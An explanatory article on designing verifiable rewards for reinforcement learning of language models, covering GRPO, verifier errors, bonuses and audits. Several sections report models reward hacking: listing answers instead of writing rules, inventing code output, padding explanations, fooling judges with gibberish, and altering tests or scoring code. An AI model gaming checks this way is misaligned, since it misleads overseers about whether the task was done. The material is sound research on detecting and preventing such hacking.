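# Designing verifiable reward functions for language models: correctness first, small bonuses second

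## What a verifiable reward is and how training uses it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) fine-tunes a language model on tasks whose answers a computer program, called a *verifier*, can check. For example, the model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and the verifier compares the final number with the known answer. The verifier then returns a score, called a *verifiable reward*, which is usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The training software adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers apply the method mostly to mathematics, programming and logic, where checking an answer is usually much easier than finding one.

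*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training algorithm described below. The name RLVR came later that year with Tülu 3, a family of openly published models built on Llama 3.1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then applied GRPO with rule-based rewards on a large scale. Its peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* that September. The method has changed little since. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) still starts from a verifier's score at the end of each response and a comparison among responses to the same prompt.

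### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it draws each token at random from a probability distribution. Two attempts at the same prompt therefore come out differently, and one may be right where the other is wrong. Training exploits that spread. Supervised fine-tuning needs a written solution for the model to imitate, whereas reinforcement learning needs only some way to score what the model produces. One step of GRPO goes like this:

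1. Take a batch of prompts and sample several complete responses to each. A response sampled in training is a *rollout*, and the rollouts for one prompt form a *group*.
2. Run the verifier on every finished rollout and record one number for each.
3. Compare each number with the average of its group. The difference, after rescaling, is the rollout's *advantage*.
4. Adjust the weights so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. Then go back to the first step with the adjusted model.

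For a sense of scale, each training step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model that *DeepSeek-R1* describes, used 32 questions with 16 rollouts apiece. The run lasted 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million scored responses, with a length limit of 32,768 tokens for most of the run and twice that at the end. On AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The reward also had a component for format, so the run is not a pure test of paying for correctness.)

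The fourth step needs a little mathematics, because it explains what a reward can and cannot do. Write π(y) for the probability that the model produces response y, and r(y) for the reward of that response. The quantity to maximise is the average reward, the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all possible responses. A change in the weights changes π(y) and leaves r(y) alone, so the gradient of this sum is the sum of r(y) · ∇π(y). Nobody can compute that directly, since the number of possible responses is astronomical. But the chain rule gives ∇π(y) = π(y) · ∇log π(y), and putting this in turns the sum into an average over the model's own samples:

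gradient of the average reward = average of r(y) · ∇log π(y)

A few rollouts are enough for a noisy estimate of it. In his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains the product's two factors separately. The term ∇log π(y) is the direction to move the weights to make the response more likely. The scalar in front sets how far to move them, and its sign determines whether the response becomes more or less likely. GRPO uses the advantage as this scalar.

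The reward is a number attached to a finished response. Training never differentiates through it, so a verifier can be a string comparison, a compiler or a suite of tests, and it need not be smooth or even written in the same programming language as the model. But the number doesn't show where a response went wrong. With a single score per response, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token in it. If a rollout contains two useless paragraphs before reaching the right answer, the update reinforces those paragraphs along with the rest. Training can correct this only by comparing many rollouts, some with the useless paragraphs and some without.

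GRPO as DeepSeek published it also limits how far the model can move in two ways. It clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, which limits the change from a single batch, and it applies a KL penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference copy of the model. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's coefficient at 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* at 0.001. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains models on mathematics before other kinds of reasoning, leaves the penalty out to encourage exploration, and Lambert reports that many reasoning projects now do the same. The design of the reward function probably matters more without the penalty, since less keeps the model near its starting behaviour if the function rewards the wrong behaviour.

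### The advantage in numbers

For rollout i in a group, with reward r_i, the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Suppose the model produces eight rollouts for one problem and two of them are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s. The mean is 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Software that computes the standard deviation with n − 1 in place of n gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The advantages add up to zero: two strong pushes up balance six weaker pushes down.

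The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success produces a large update, and so does a rare failure. Giving a right answer a reward of 10 instead of 1, or adding 5 points to every rollout, leaves every figure in the table unchanged, because only the relative differences between rollouts in the same group affect the model.

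Subtracting the mean reward makes gradient estimates less noisy. With raw rewards of 1 and 0, a wrong rollout's gradient would be multiplied by zero, so the model would learn nothing from it. If all rewards were positive, training would push up the probability of every sampled response, including bad ones. The expected gradient would still point in the right direction, but individual estimates would be noisy, and Lambert points out that the noise is worse where rewards are sparse. Older algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) deal with this by training a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

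*DeepSeekMath* offers some evidence that making wrong answers less likely during training helps. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO did better on two benchmarks than a method that reinforces all correct answers equally and ignores wrong ones. But the GRPO runs used scores from a learned model, while the other method used scores from a rule, so the difference in scoring may also have affected the results.

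The top and bottom rows of the table matter most for a designer. When the rollouts in a group are all wrong or all right, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) *Reasoning Curriculum* discards such groups and trains only on those with at least one right and one wrong answer. A reward is *sparse* when nearly all rollouts get the same value, so that most groups have zero advantages and provide little signal for the updates.

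Sparse rewards are as much a sampling problem as a scoring problem, because training can only reinforce a solution that some rollout has already reached. Consistent with this, *DeepSeekMath* reports that after reinforcement learning, the majority answer among many samples was right more often, but the chance that at least one sample was right did not improve. This result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model in 2024 and may not hold for longer training on harder problems.

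### A program that checks, or a model that judges

The score could also come from a *learned reward model*, a second neural network that developers train to predict how good a response is, often using pairs of responses with the better one marked. It can score essays and advice, which have no answer key. But it only approximates what people want, and training will push the language model toward responses that the reward model overrates.

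The original GRPO experiments used a learned reward model even for mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* dropped it for reasoning tasks and instead compared final answers with known ones or ran code against test cases. DeepSeek says it did this because it had observed that neural reward models are open to exploitation in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes more computation and complicates the pipeline. For general helpfulness, which no program could check, the company still used a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. It used that model only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because it found that longer exposure could lead to exploitation. This is one developer's account of its own runs.

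*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) treats the verifier as a function that returns 1 or 0 for each pair of question and output, and defines the model's success probability as the chance that the verifier accepts a sampled output. The average reward equals this probability, so training raises the rate at which the verifier accepts outputs. Acceptance matches correctness only to the extent that the verifier makes no mistakes, and training reinforces any wrong answers the verifier accepts as strongly as right ones. *RLFR* (2025), a paper on adding a further reward to RLVR, credits verifiable rewards with "robustness against reward hacking". That is fair as a comparison with learned reward models but too strong as a general statement.

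### Bonuses and reward hacking

The *correctness reward* is the part of the reward that depends on whether the response solved the task. A *bonus*, which researchers also call a shaping reward, is any reward or penalty for something else. For example, a response might earn a bonus for putting its answer between prescribed tags, keeping under a length limit or calling a calculator.

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing what the designer wanted, or while doing less of it. For example, if a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they close, some of them will start hanging up on customers with difficult problems. They close more calls and help fewer customers without breaking any rules of the pay scheme. A language model can do the same thing without intending to cheat. If some rollouts contain a rewarded feature by chance, and the feature earns points whether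 or not the answer is right, training makes the feature more common.

Bonuses are still appealing to designers because the correctness reward is coarse. A proof with nine sound steps and an error in the tenth gets the same 0 as a page of gibberish. *RLFR* criticizes outcome rewards in general for ignoring useful exploration in responses that end in a wrong answer. On hard problems, the correctness reward may be 0 for every rollout in group after group. A bonus for tags or length, by contrast, usually differs between rollouts from the first step of training, because a model can follow the format or fail to follow it on any problem, however hard.

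Bonuses are risky because they can determine the whole direction of an update when every response in a group earns the same correctness reward. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, and three of the eight responses use the prescribed tags. The correctness reward is 0 for all eight, so it contributes nothing to the advantages, and only the tag bonus affects the update. Making the bonus small does not by itself make the update small, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes the model more likely to write tags around a wrong answer.

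## Writing the correctness check

The rest of the reward depends on the correctness check. For example, a rule that gives bonuses only for correct answers is only as good as the verifier that decides which answers are correct. The verifier can make a *false negative* error, rejecting a correct response, or a *false positive* error, accepting a wrong one. False negatives mostly slow training down, but false positives can teach the model to give wrong responses, depending on what those false positives have in common.

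### Mathematics: extract, normalise, compare

A verifier for mathematics first has to find the final answer in a response that may run to thousands of words. The prompt usually tells the model where to put it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ask for the answer inside LaTeX's box command, and their program reads whatever the box contains. This can cause false negatives, because a response scores 0 if it gives the right answer in plain prose or hits the length limit before it reaches the box. Searching the whole response for the known answer would avoid these errors, but it would also give a 1 to a response that lists several candidates or mentions the right number before reaching a wrong conclusion.

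The second step, normalisation, rewrites the extracted answer and the known answer in a common form. The program strips spaces and typesetting commands, and converts 1/2 and 0.5 to the same value. If it normalises too little, it rejects correct answers, such as "180 minutes" where the answer key has "3 hours" (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *From Accuracy to Robustness*). Deleting all units goes too far, because the program then accepts 5 centimetres for 5 metres.

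The last step tests whether the two answers are equal. Comparing strings is the simplest method and the most brittle. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of 1/e² − 1/6, which a string comparison rejects when the key has the equivalent (6 − e²)/(6e²). A better program parses both answers as algebra and checks whether their difference simplifies to zero. It can also evaluate both numerically and accept a small difference, but any tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding will accept some wrong answers that are close to the right one.

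Huang and colleagues measured how often such programs fail. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training sets, collected 8,000 model responses, and had GPT-4o label whether each answer matched the key. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000. They ran three popular rule-based verifiers on the responses of one strong model. The verifiers' *precision*, the share of accepted answers that were right, was above 99%. Their *recall*, the share of right answers that they accepted, averaged only 86% and fell to 78% on a harder dataset. Recall was also lower for stronger models, which solve more of the problems whose answers take complicated forms. On general science questions, one of the three verifiers recognised only 47% of the right answers.

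### Code: run the tests

A verifier for code extracts the program from the response, runs it in isolation, and compares its behaviour with a set of tests. The strictest reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Rewarding the share of tests passed gives partial credit.

False negatives come from tests that require more than the task does. A test may require one ordering of a list where any order would do, or set a time limit that a correct but slow program misses. Other tests are wrong. Running a known correct solution through the suite first, as Plesner and colleagues did, catches many of these errors.

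False positives occur when a program fails only on inputs that the tests never try. They also occur when the model can see the tests and writes a program that reproduces the expected outputs without computing them, so some tests should be hidden. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) warns that a verifier can reward code that doesn't do the task if it runs only visible tests or treats printed output as evidence of correctness. The program also shouldn't be able to access the tests. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier cases in which models passed by altering the tests or the scoring code.

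Weak test suites are common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit by Rajan of two public code benchmarks, which found that the tests for 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Zhang then tested whether such gaps damage training by comparing two sets of GRPO runs. Both sets trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short Python problems for 400 steps, with the same five random seeds. The reward came from the original tests in one set, about three per problem, and from about 105 automatically generated tests per problem in the other.

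The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points but did almost no measurable harm. On held-out problems, the runs with the larger suite finished only 0.2 points ahead (90% interval: −0.4 to +0.7). The share of false positives stayed flat throughout training and didn't grow in two other model families either. Zhang also checked all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the weak tests but failed the larger suite, and confirmed real bugs in only 48% of them. The larger suite therefore probably rejected some acceptable programs, so adding tests doesn't guarantee fewer false negatives.

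This is the best evidence that a designer can tolerate some false positives, but it comes from small models and short runs, and Zhang does not claim that the result holds beyond them.

### Instruction following: check the constraints

Many instructions contain requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, a keyword to include or a number of bullet points. The verifier checks each constraint separately, and the reward is the share that the response satisfies. Ambiguous constraints can cause false negatives, for instance when a word limit doesn't specify whether a hyphenated word counts as one word or two. False positives are more serious because the verifier checks only the constraints, so a response can earn full reward without answering the question.

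*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a response's quality can drop when a model has to pass a check. In one example, a panel of model judges scored DeepSeek V4 Pro's response to a request 9.33 out of 10 for quality. After the researchers added the constraint that the response contain exactly five numbers, the model returned little more than five numbers. This response passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality.

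They then trained five model configurations, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with GRPO on about 95,000 prompts, using only the constraint checks as the reward. On the benchmark IFBench, average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%. Average response quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96, and it fell in all five configurations. Publicly released models show the same pattern. In three matched pairs from the OLMo 3 family, the checkpoint after reinforcement learning satisfied more constraints and gave worse answers than the checkpoint before it. (Those checkpoints had trained on other tasks as well, so they are weaker evidence than the controlled runs.)

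Yoon and colleagues found that most of the loss of quality was avoidable, though some is not, since a constraint can get in the way of a good answer. Their method, CALIF, estimates whether a response still addresses the request by measuring the probability that the original model assigns to it when the prompt contains only the request. CALIF gives a bonus of 0.1 when that probability lies between two reference values and the response satisfies at least one constraint. It sets the whole reward to zero above the upper value, because the model learned to write repetitive text when the researchers rewarded probability without a ceiling. With CALIF, quality held at 4.59 and constraint satisfaction rose to 34.6%, a gain less than half as large as the one measured without it.

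Debugging would not have fixed the original reward, because each check did what its author intended. Before looking for bugs, a designer should therefore ask what useless responses could pass the checks.

### The arithmetic of random errors

Let FN be the probability that the verifier rejects a correct response and FP the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A correct response then earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP. The gap between them, which is 1 with a perfect verifier, shrinks to

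(1 − FN) − FP = 1 − FN − FP

Huang and colleagues report a verifier with 86% recall and 99% precision. If 500 of 1,000 responses are correct, it accepts 430 correct responses and about 4 wrong ones. The false negative rate (FN) is then 0.14, the false positive rate (FP) is about 0.01, and the gap (1 − FN − FP) is about 0.85.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects GRPO. The expected difference in advantage between a correct and a wrong rollout is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the earlier group, where two of eight rollouts were correct and the standard deviation was 0.433, a perfect verifier gives a difference of 1 / 0.433 = 2.31. If FN is 0.2 and FP is 0.1, the verifier accepts 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 27.5% of rollouts, the standard deviation rises to 0.447, and the difference falls to 0.7 / 0.447 = 1.57. Each update then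 carries about two thirds of the original signal but still points the right way on average.

In their model, therefore, random errors change how fast training converges but not what it converges to, as long as the gap is positive. If the gap is zero, the language model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the language model gets worse. They found the same switch from improvement to decline at zero when they injected errors at controlled rates in experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems.

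Plesner and colleagues tested tolerance of wrong rewards more directly. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and inverted all the rewards in randomly chosen groups, making the choice afresh each time. With 20% of groups inverted, the average score was within 1 point of the clean run's 89. It was about 2 points lower than the clean run at 30%, and it dropped substantially at 40%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the result doesn't establish a safe level. Inverting individual rollouts' rewards also seemed to do more harm than inverting whole groups at the same rate, though most of those comparisons rest on one or two seeds.

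### Why a systematic false positive is worse

Real verifiers make the same mistake each time they grade the same kind of response, so the arithmetic above, which assumes random errors, does not apply to them.

Suppose a verifier has one flaw: it accepts any response that contains a certain pattern. The model solves 10% of a set of hard problems when it tries in the ordinary way. By chance, 1% of its rollouts contain the pattern, always with a wrong answer. Out of 1,000 rollouts, the verifier accepts:

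- all 10 that contain the pattern
- 99 of the 990 ordinary attempts, which are correct

The verifier accepts 10 of 901 wrong responses, a false positive rate of 1.1%. It has no false negatives, so the gap is 0.99 and the verifier looks nearly perfect. If the 1,000 rollouts are treated as one large group, however, the mean reward is 0.109 and the standard deviation is 0.312, so an accepted rollout gets an advantage of +2.86 and a rejected one gets −0.35. An ordinary attempt succeeds one time in ten, so its advantage averages −0.03, while the pattern gets +2.86 every time.

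Training will therefore make the pattern more common. Suppose it spreads to half of all rollouts while ordinary attempts still succeed 10% of the time. The average reward rises from 0.11 to 0.55, but true accuracy falls from 9.9% to 5% and the false positive rate reaches 53%. (This simplified example ignores that training would also improve the ordinary attempts.) The reward curve looks like success, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training record alone cannot in general reveal such errors.

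In experiments of this kind, Egashira and colleagues planted one flaw at a time in an exact verifier for sums of decimal numbers and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. With the exact verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors delayed this rise but did not change the final accuracy much. Systematic false negatives had the same effect, even when the verifier rejected every answer written in English. In that case, the Qwen model switched to Chinese, the OLMo model learned to add repetitive text that confused the language detector, and both went on to improve at arithmetic.

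Systematic false positives had worse effects. When the verifier accepted answers that were close to correct, by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, and accuracy stalled. When it accepted any response containing a chosen keyword, the damage depended on what other behaviour came with that word. With "Certainly", the models added a polite opening to mostly sound arithmetic and then stopped improving. With "python", they wrote code that nothing executed and invented its output, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero.

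The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. Halving the band of accepted near misses, so that only errors on one side passed, lowered the initial false positive rate but made the final result worse. Using the exact verifier on one step in ten mostly rescued the runs that had stalled, but preventing the collapse required using it on half of the steps.

These results seem to contradict Zhang's, in which false positives had little effect. This is probably because a single habit could exploit the planted flaws on every problem, whereas the gaps in Zhang's test suites were specific to particular problems. In the largest category of false positives that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different. The most worrying flaws are therefore those that one simple behaviour can trigger across the whole training set.

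### Models that list the answers

Helff and colleagues studied such a flaw in a logic task. The prompt describes trains, some labelled eastbound and some westbound, and the model must write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checks whether the rule gives each train in the problem the right label. A response that lists the eastbound trains by name passes, although it contains no rule.

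To detect this, the researchers ran each answer through a second check with all the trains and cars renamed. Only a real rule, not a list of names, still works after the renaming. Across 1,000 problems, GPT-5 took the shortcut 4 times and GPT-5 nano 368 times, including on 184 of the 250 hardest problems. GPT-5 mini never took it at low reasoning effort, but did so 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at high effort. Shortcuts clustered on hard problems, as expected from the worked example above, because a trick that always works helps most where ordinary attempts usually fail.

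The researchers conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with verifiable rewards, since the models without such training took none. That comparison is weaker than it sounds. They only presume how OpenAI trained the GPT models, and two OLMo 3 models that definitely had this training took no shortcuts either. (A later version with a longer run of it, OLMo 3.1, took 13.)

Their training experiment is much better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original check as its reward and the other with the renaming check. With the original check as the reward, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. Then the score on the original check kept rising while the score on the renaming check levelled off, and the difference reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check as the reward, the difference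 stayed near zero. The renaming check needs no judge or extra data, only a second run of the same program on a renamed copy of the problem.

Learning to game checks may also cause harm beyond the task. Zhang summarises *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) as showing that a model that learns to hack can become broadly misaligned, meaning its conduct conflicts more widely with what its developers intended. Zhang adds that this spread depends on the behaviour counting as cheating. An honest attempt that wrongly passes weak tests may not have the same effect, and Zhang's experiment didn't test whether it does.

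### Seven degraded verifiers against an exact one

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where they could measure a verifier's error exactly, which isn't possible in most tasks. An access policy allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. The model has to state the decision and cite the features that explain it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. The true score rewards citing those features and penalises citing others.

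The researchers then degraded this exact verifier in seven ways, trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps, and tracked the true score throughout. Before training, they also measured each verifier's *selection error*, which is how often it ranks the worse of two explanations above the better one. Guessing would give 0.5. The model's true score before reinforcement learning was 0.731.

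| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | True score after training (one figure per run) |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| The right decision, whatever the explanation | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Citing the features that mattered, with no penalty for extras | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| The exact score, misreading 5% of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
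| The same, misreading 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| The same, misreading 30% | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| The exact score, with similar features merged | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| The exact score, with one policy rule missing | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| The exact score, with a language model reading the citations | 0.090 | 0.865 |

When trained with either of the two verifiers that did not penalize superfluous citations, the model learned to pad its explanations with them. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three would have been enough. The verifier's score approached its maximum while the true score fell below its starting value.

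Rewarding only the decision failed for a different reason. The model already got nearly all decisions right, so every rollout in the group earned the same reward on 137 of the 150 steps, and the model learned nothing from those steps. The goal here was a good explanation, and a correct decision is little evidence of one. Rewarding the final answer does not have this defect when the answer is the goal and the problems are hard enough.

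The misreading rates here aren't comparable with those in the experiments of Plesner and colleagues, where random misreading looks less harmful. Misreading each of ten features with probability 0.15 corrupts about 80% of responses. Merging similar features and dropping a policy rule did little damage, because verifiers with these errors still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and GRPO uses only the reward differences within a group.

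Arunkumar and colleagues conclude from this pattern that verifiers that overrate responses do more damage than verifiers that underrate them, so a designer who has to choose should err on the strict side. The direction of this result is better established than its size. In ten further runs with other software, models and settings, the verifier that rewarded merely sufficient citations always did some harm, and the harm exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. But the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

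Arunkumar and colleagues also recommend measuring selection error before training. This is compatible with Egashira and colleagues' finding that initial error rates predict little, as long as the measurement includes the right cases. Arunkumar and colleagues deliberately included padded explanations in their test set, so their audit could expose the weakness that training would later exploit. A sample of the untrained model's ordinary responses might contain hardly any padding.

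An audit of this kind takes little effort. For mathematics, it requires a few hundred labelled answers, including correct answers in unusual forms, near misses, empty answers and lists of candidates. For code, Zhang drew 16 solutions per problem from the model before training and looked for those that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. This predicted well on which problems wrong programs would later earn reward (a rank correlation of 0.80). Ray goes further, testing the verifier on many generated inputs to find ones that it wrongly accepts.

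### Rules or a model judge?

Instead of using hand-written rules, a language model can read the answer and the key and decide whether they match. The best argument for rules is that they almost never accepted a wrong answer in the tests by Huang and colleagues, and that their false negatives usually slow training without making it fail. Rules are also fast, and persuasive wording has no effect on them.

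The best argument for adding a judge is that rejecting correct answers can delay learning for a long time, and the model may never catch up. If the rules reject half of all correct science answers, the model spends much of its training learning to avoid correct answers in unfamiliar forms. If they reject every correct answer to a problem, it learns nothing from that problem. Huang and colleagues tried a hybrid in which a 1.5-billion-parameter judge checked only the answers that the rules had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 55.0 with rules alone, and took about a quarter more time to train. On science questions the advantage was 3.6 points. Longer training with rules alone didn't close the gap.

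Fine-tuning the judge on labelled examples made it more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to fool with strange ones. Its precision on the rejected answers rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But after about 450 steps of training against this judge, the model began producing single symbols or stretches of gibberish, which the judge accepted. The reward rose sharply while true accuracy fell, and even the best checkpoint scored only 55.6.

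The researchers then attacked a range of judges with 13 types of nonsense answer. Larger general models were fooled less often on average, but a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics accepted 12% of the answers, against 1.2% for a general model of the same size. Judges that write out their reasoning before deciding were much easier to fool than xVerify, a family of judges trained to output only a verdict. In a training run with a 3-billion-parameter xVerify judge, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout.

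Judges can work, but their quality varies widely. Plesner and colleagues found that replacing test execution with a 30-billion-parameter judge lowered the peak score from 0.900 to 0.871, while a 4-billion-parameter judge lowered it to 0.704 (one run each). The evidence favours using rules wherever they recognise most correct answers, and rewriting them when an audit finds common forms of answer that they miss. Where that isn't enough, a judge that gives only a verdict can review the answers the rules reject, provided it has first been tested on the kind of nonsense that training is likely to produce.

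## Measuring how sparse the reward is, and getting more signal without changing it

Even a perfect verifier gives no training signal when all the rollouts in a group earn the same score. How often this happens depends on the model's success rate on the prompt and the size of the group, and a designer can measure it before training starts. If it happens too often, the designer can get more signal from a plain reward of 1 or 0 in several ways. These are worth trying before adding a bonus, which the model could earn without solving the task.

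### How often a group is mixed

Let p be the probability that a single rollout solves the prompt, and G the number of rollouts in the group. If the rollouts are independent, all of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G and all of them are right with probability p^G. Any other outcome is a mixed group, so

probability of a mixed group = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

| Success rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
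|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt the model solves 90% of the time gives the same figures as one it solves 10% of the time. A group of eight is mixed at least half the time when the success rate is between about 8% and 92%.

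Real training sets contain many prompts outside that range. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. With groups of eight, 44% would be unanimous, and with groups of 64, 17% still would be. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%. Some of these problems could still give signal, because a problem with a true success rate of 1% has a 53% chance of producing no success in 64 attempts. Bay and Yearick's conclusion that all 11.2% give no signal at any group size is therefore too strong.

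Sparsity can be measured before a run by sampling the starting model several times on each prompt and counting the all-wrong and all-right groups separately. All-wrong groups call for easier prompts or some help, and all-right groups call for harder prompts. A few attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate on a hard prompt. At 95% confidence, eight failures in a row are compatible with any success rate up to about 31%, and 64 failures with any rate up to about 4.6%. The count also needs repeating during training, because the model produces more all-right groups as it masters prompts.

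### A coding run in which 74% of groups gave no signal

Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, counted unanimous groups during a training run. They trained LLaMA-3.2-1B with GRPO on 200 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, with four rollouts per group. The model earned almost no reward for about the first 600 steps. Over the whole run, 83% of the responses scored 0 and 74% of the groups had zero advantages. The model was very small and the groups were small, so these figures are not typical of larger runs.

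The average success rate alone would have understated the problem. If every problem had had a 17% success rate throughout the run, the formula would give 48% unanimous groups, not 74%. The successes must have been concentrated on some problems or later in the run.

*When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Its starting model, a version of Qwen3-8B, solved about 11% of 3,200 software-repair tasks. But it solved 342 of them 99% of the time, and the other 2,858 less than 1% of the time on average. If every task had a success rate of 11%, 60% of groups of eight attempts would be mixed, containing both successes and failures. With the actual split, fewer than 3% would be. A designer should therefore look at the success rate of each prompt, or count the mixed groups.

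### One score for thousands of tokens

Mixed groups also have a weakness, because GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. In one of Hou and colleagues' settings, an attempt at a software task averaged about 84 turns, each with its own reasoning and commands, and a single score at the end covered all of them. One failed attempt passed 471 existing tests and one of the two tests written for the bug, but it scored 0, the same as an attempt that changed nothing.

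A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.08 bits on average when 1% of rollouts pass. That is very little information for working out which of several thousand tokens mattered. Most of the remedies below produce more mixed groups but do little to identify those tokens.

### How the standard deviation sets the size of the update

Some mixed groups contribute more than others. Bay and Yearick prove an identity that gives each group's contribution when rewards are 0 or 1.

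Let m be the share of correct rollouts in a group. The standard deviation of the rewards is then σ = √(m(1 − m)). A correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − m)/σ and a wrong one has −m/σ. Each rollout also has a direction in which to move the weights to make it more likely, the ∇log π of the first section. Write S_right for the average direction of the correct rollouts and S_wrong for that of the wrong ones. Multiplying each direction by its advantage and averaging over the group gives

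m · (1 − m)/σ · S_right − (1 − m) · m/σ · S_wrong = σ · (S_right − S_wrong)

because m(1 − m) equals σ². The update moves the model from its wrong answers toward its right ones, and the standard deviation that GRPO divides by reappears as the multiplier.

In a group of eight, the multiplier is 0 with no correct rollouts, 0.33 with one, 0.43 with two and 0.50 with four. A lone success has the largest advantage in the earlier table, +2.65, but only one rollout carries that advantage, so the group as a whole moves the model about two thirds as far as an even split does. A single success in eight still gives much more signal than none.

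The variant Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, so its multiplier is σ² instead of σ. One success in eight attempts then has only 44% of the effect of an even split, which shifts weight away from hard prompts (and from very easy ones). In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 99%, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. Each prompt in that simulation was a single adjustable probability, not a task for a language model, so the result illustrates the direction of the effect better than its size.

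The identity holds exactly for the first update on a fresh batch, ignoring clipping and the KL penalty. Bay and Yearick call σ the length of the update, which is strictly true only when the difference between S_right and S_wrong has length one, as in their simulation. In a language model that length varies from prompt to prompt, so σ is a useful but incomplete measure of how much a prompt contributes. The identity also assumes that rewards take only two values, so it no longer applies once a designer adds a bonus.

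### Choosing prompts near 50% success

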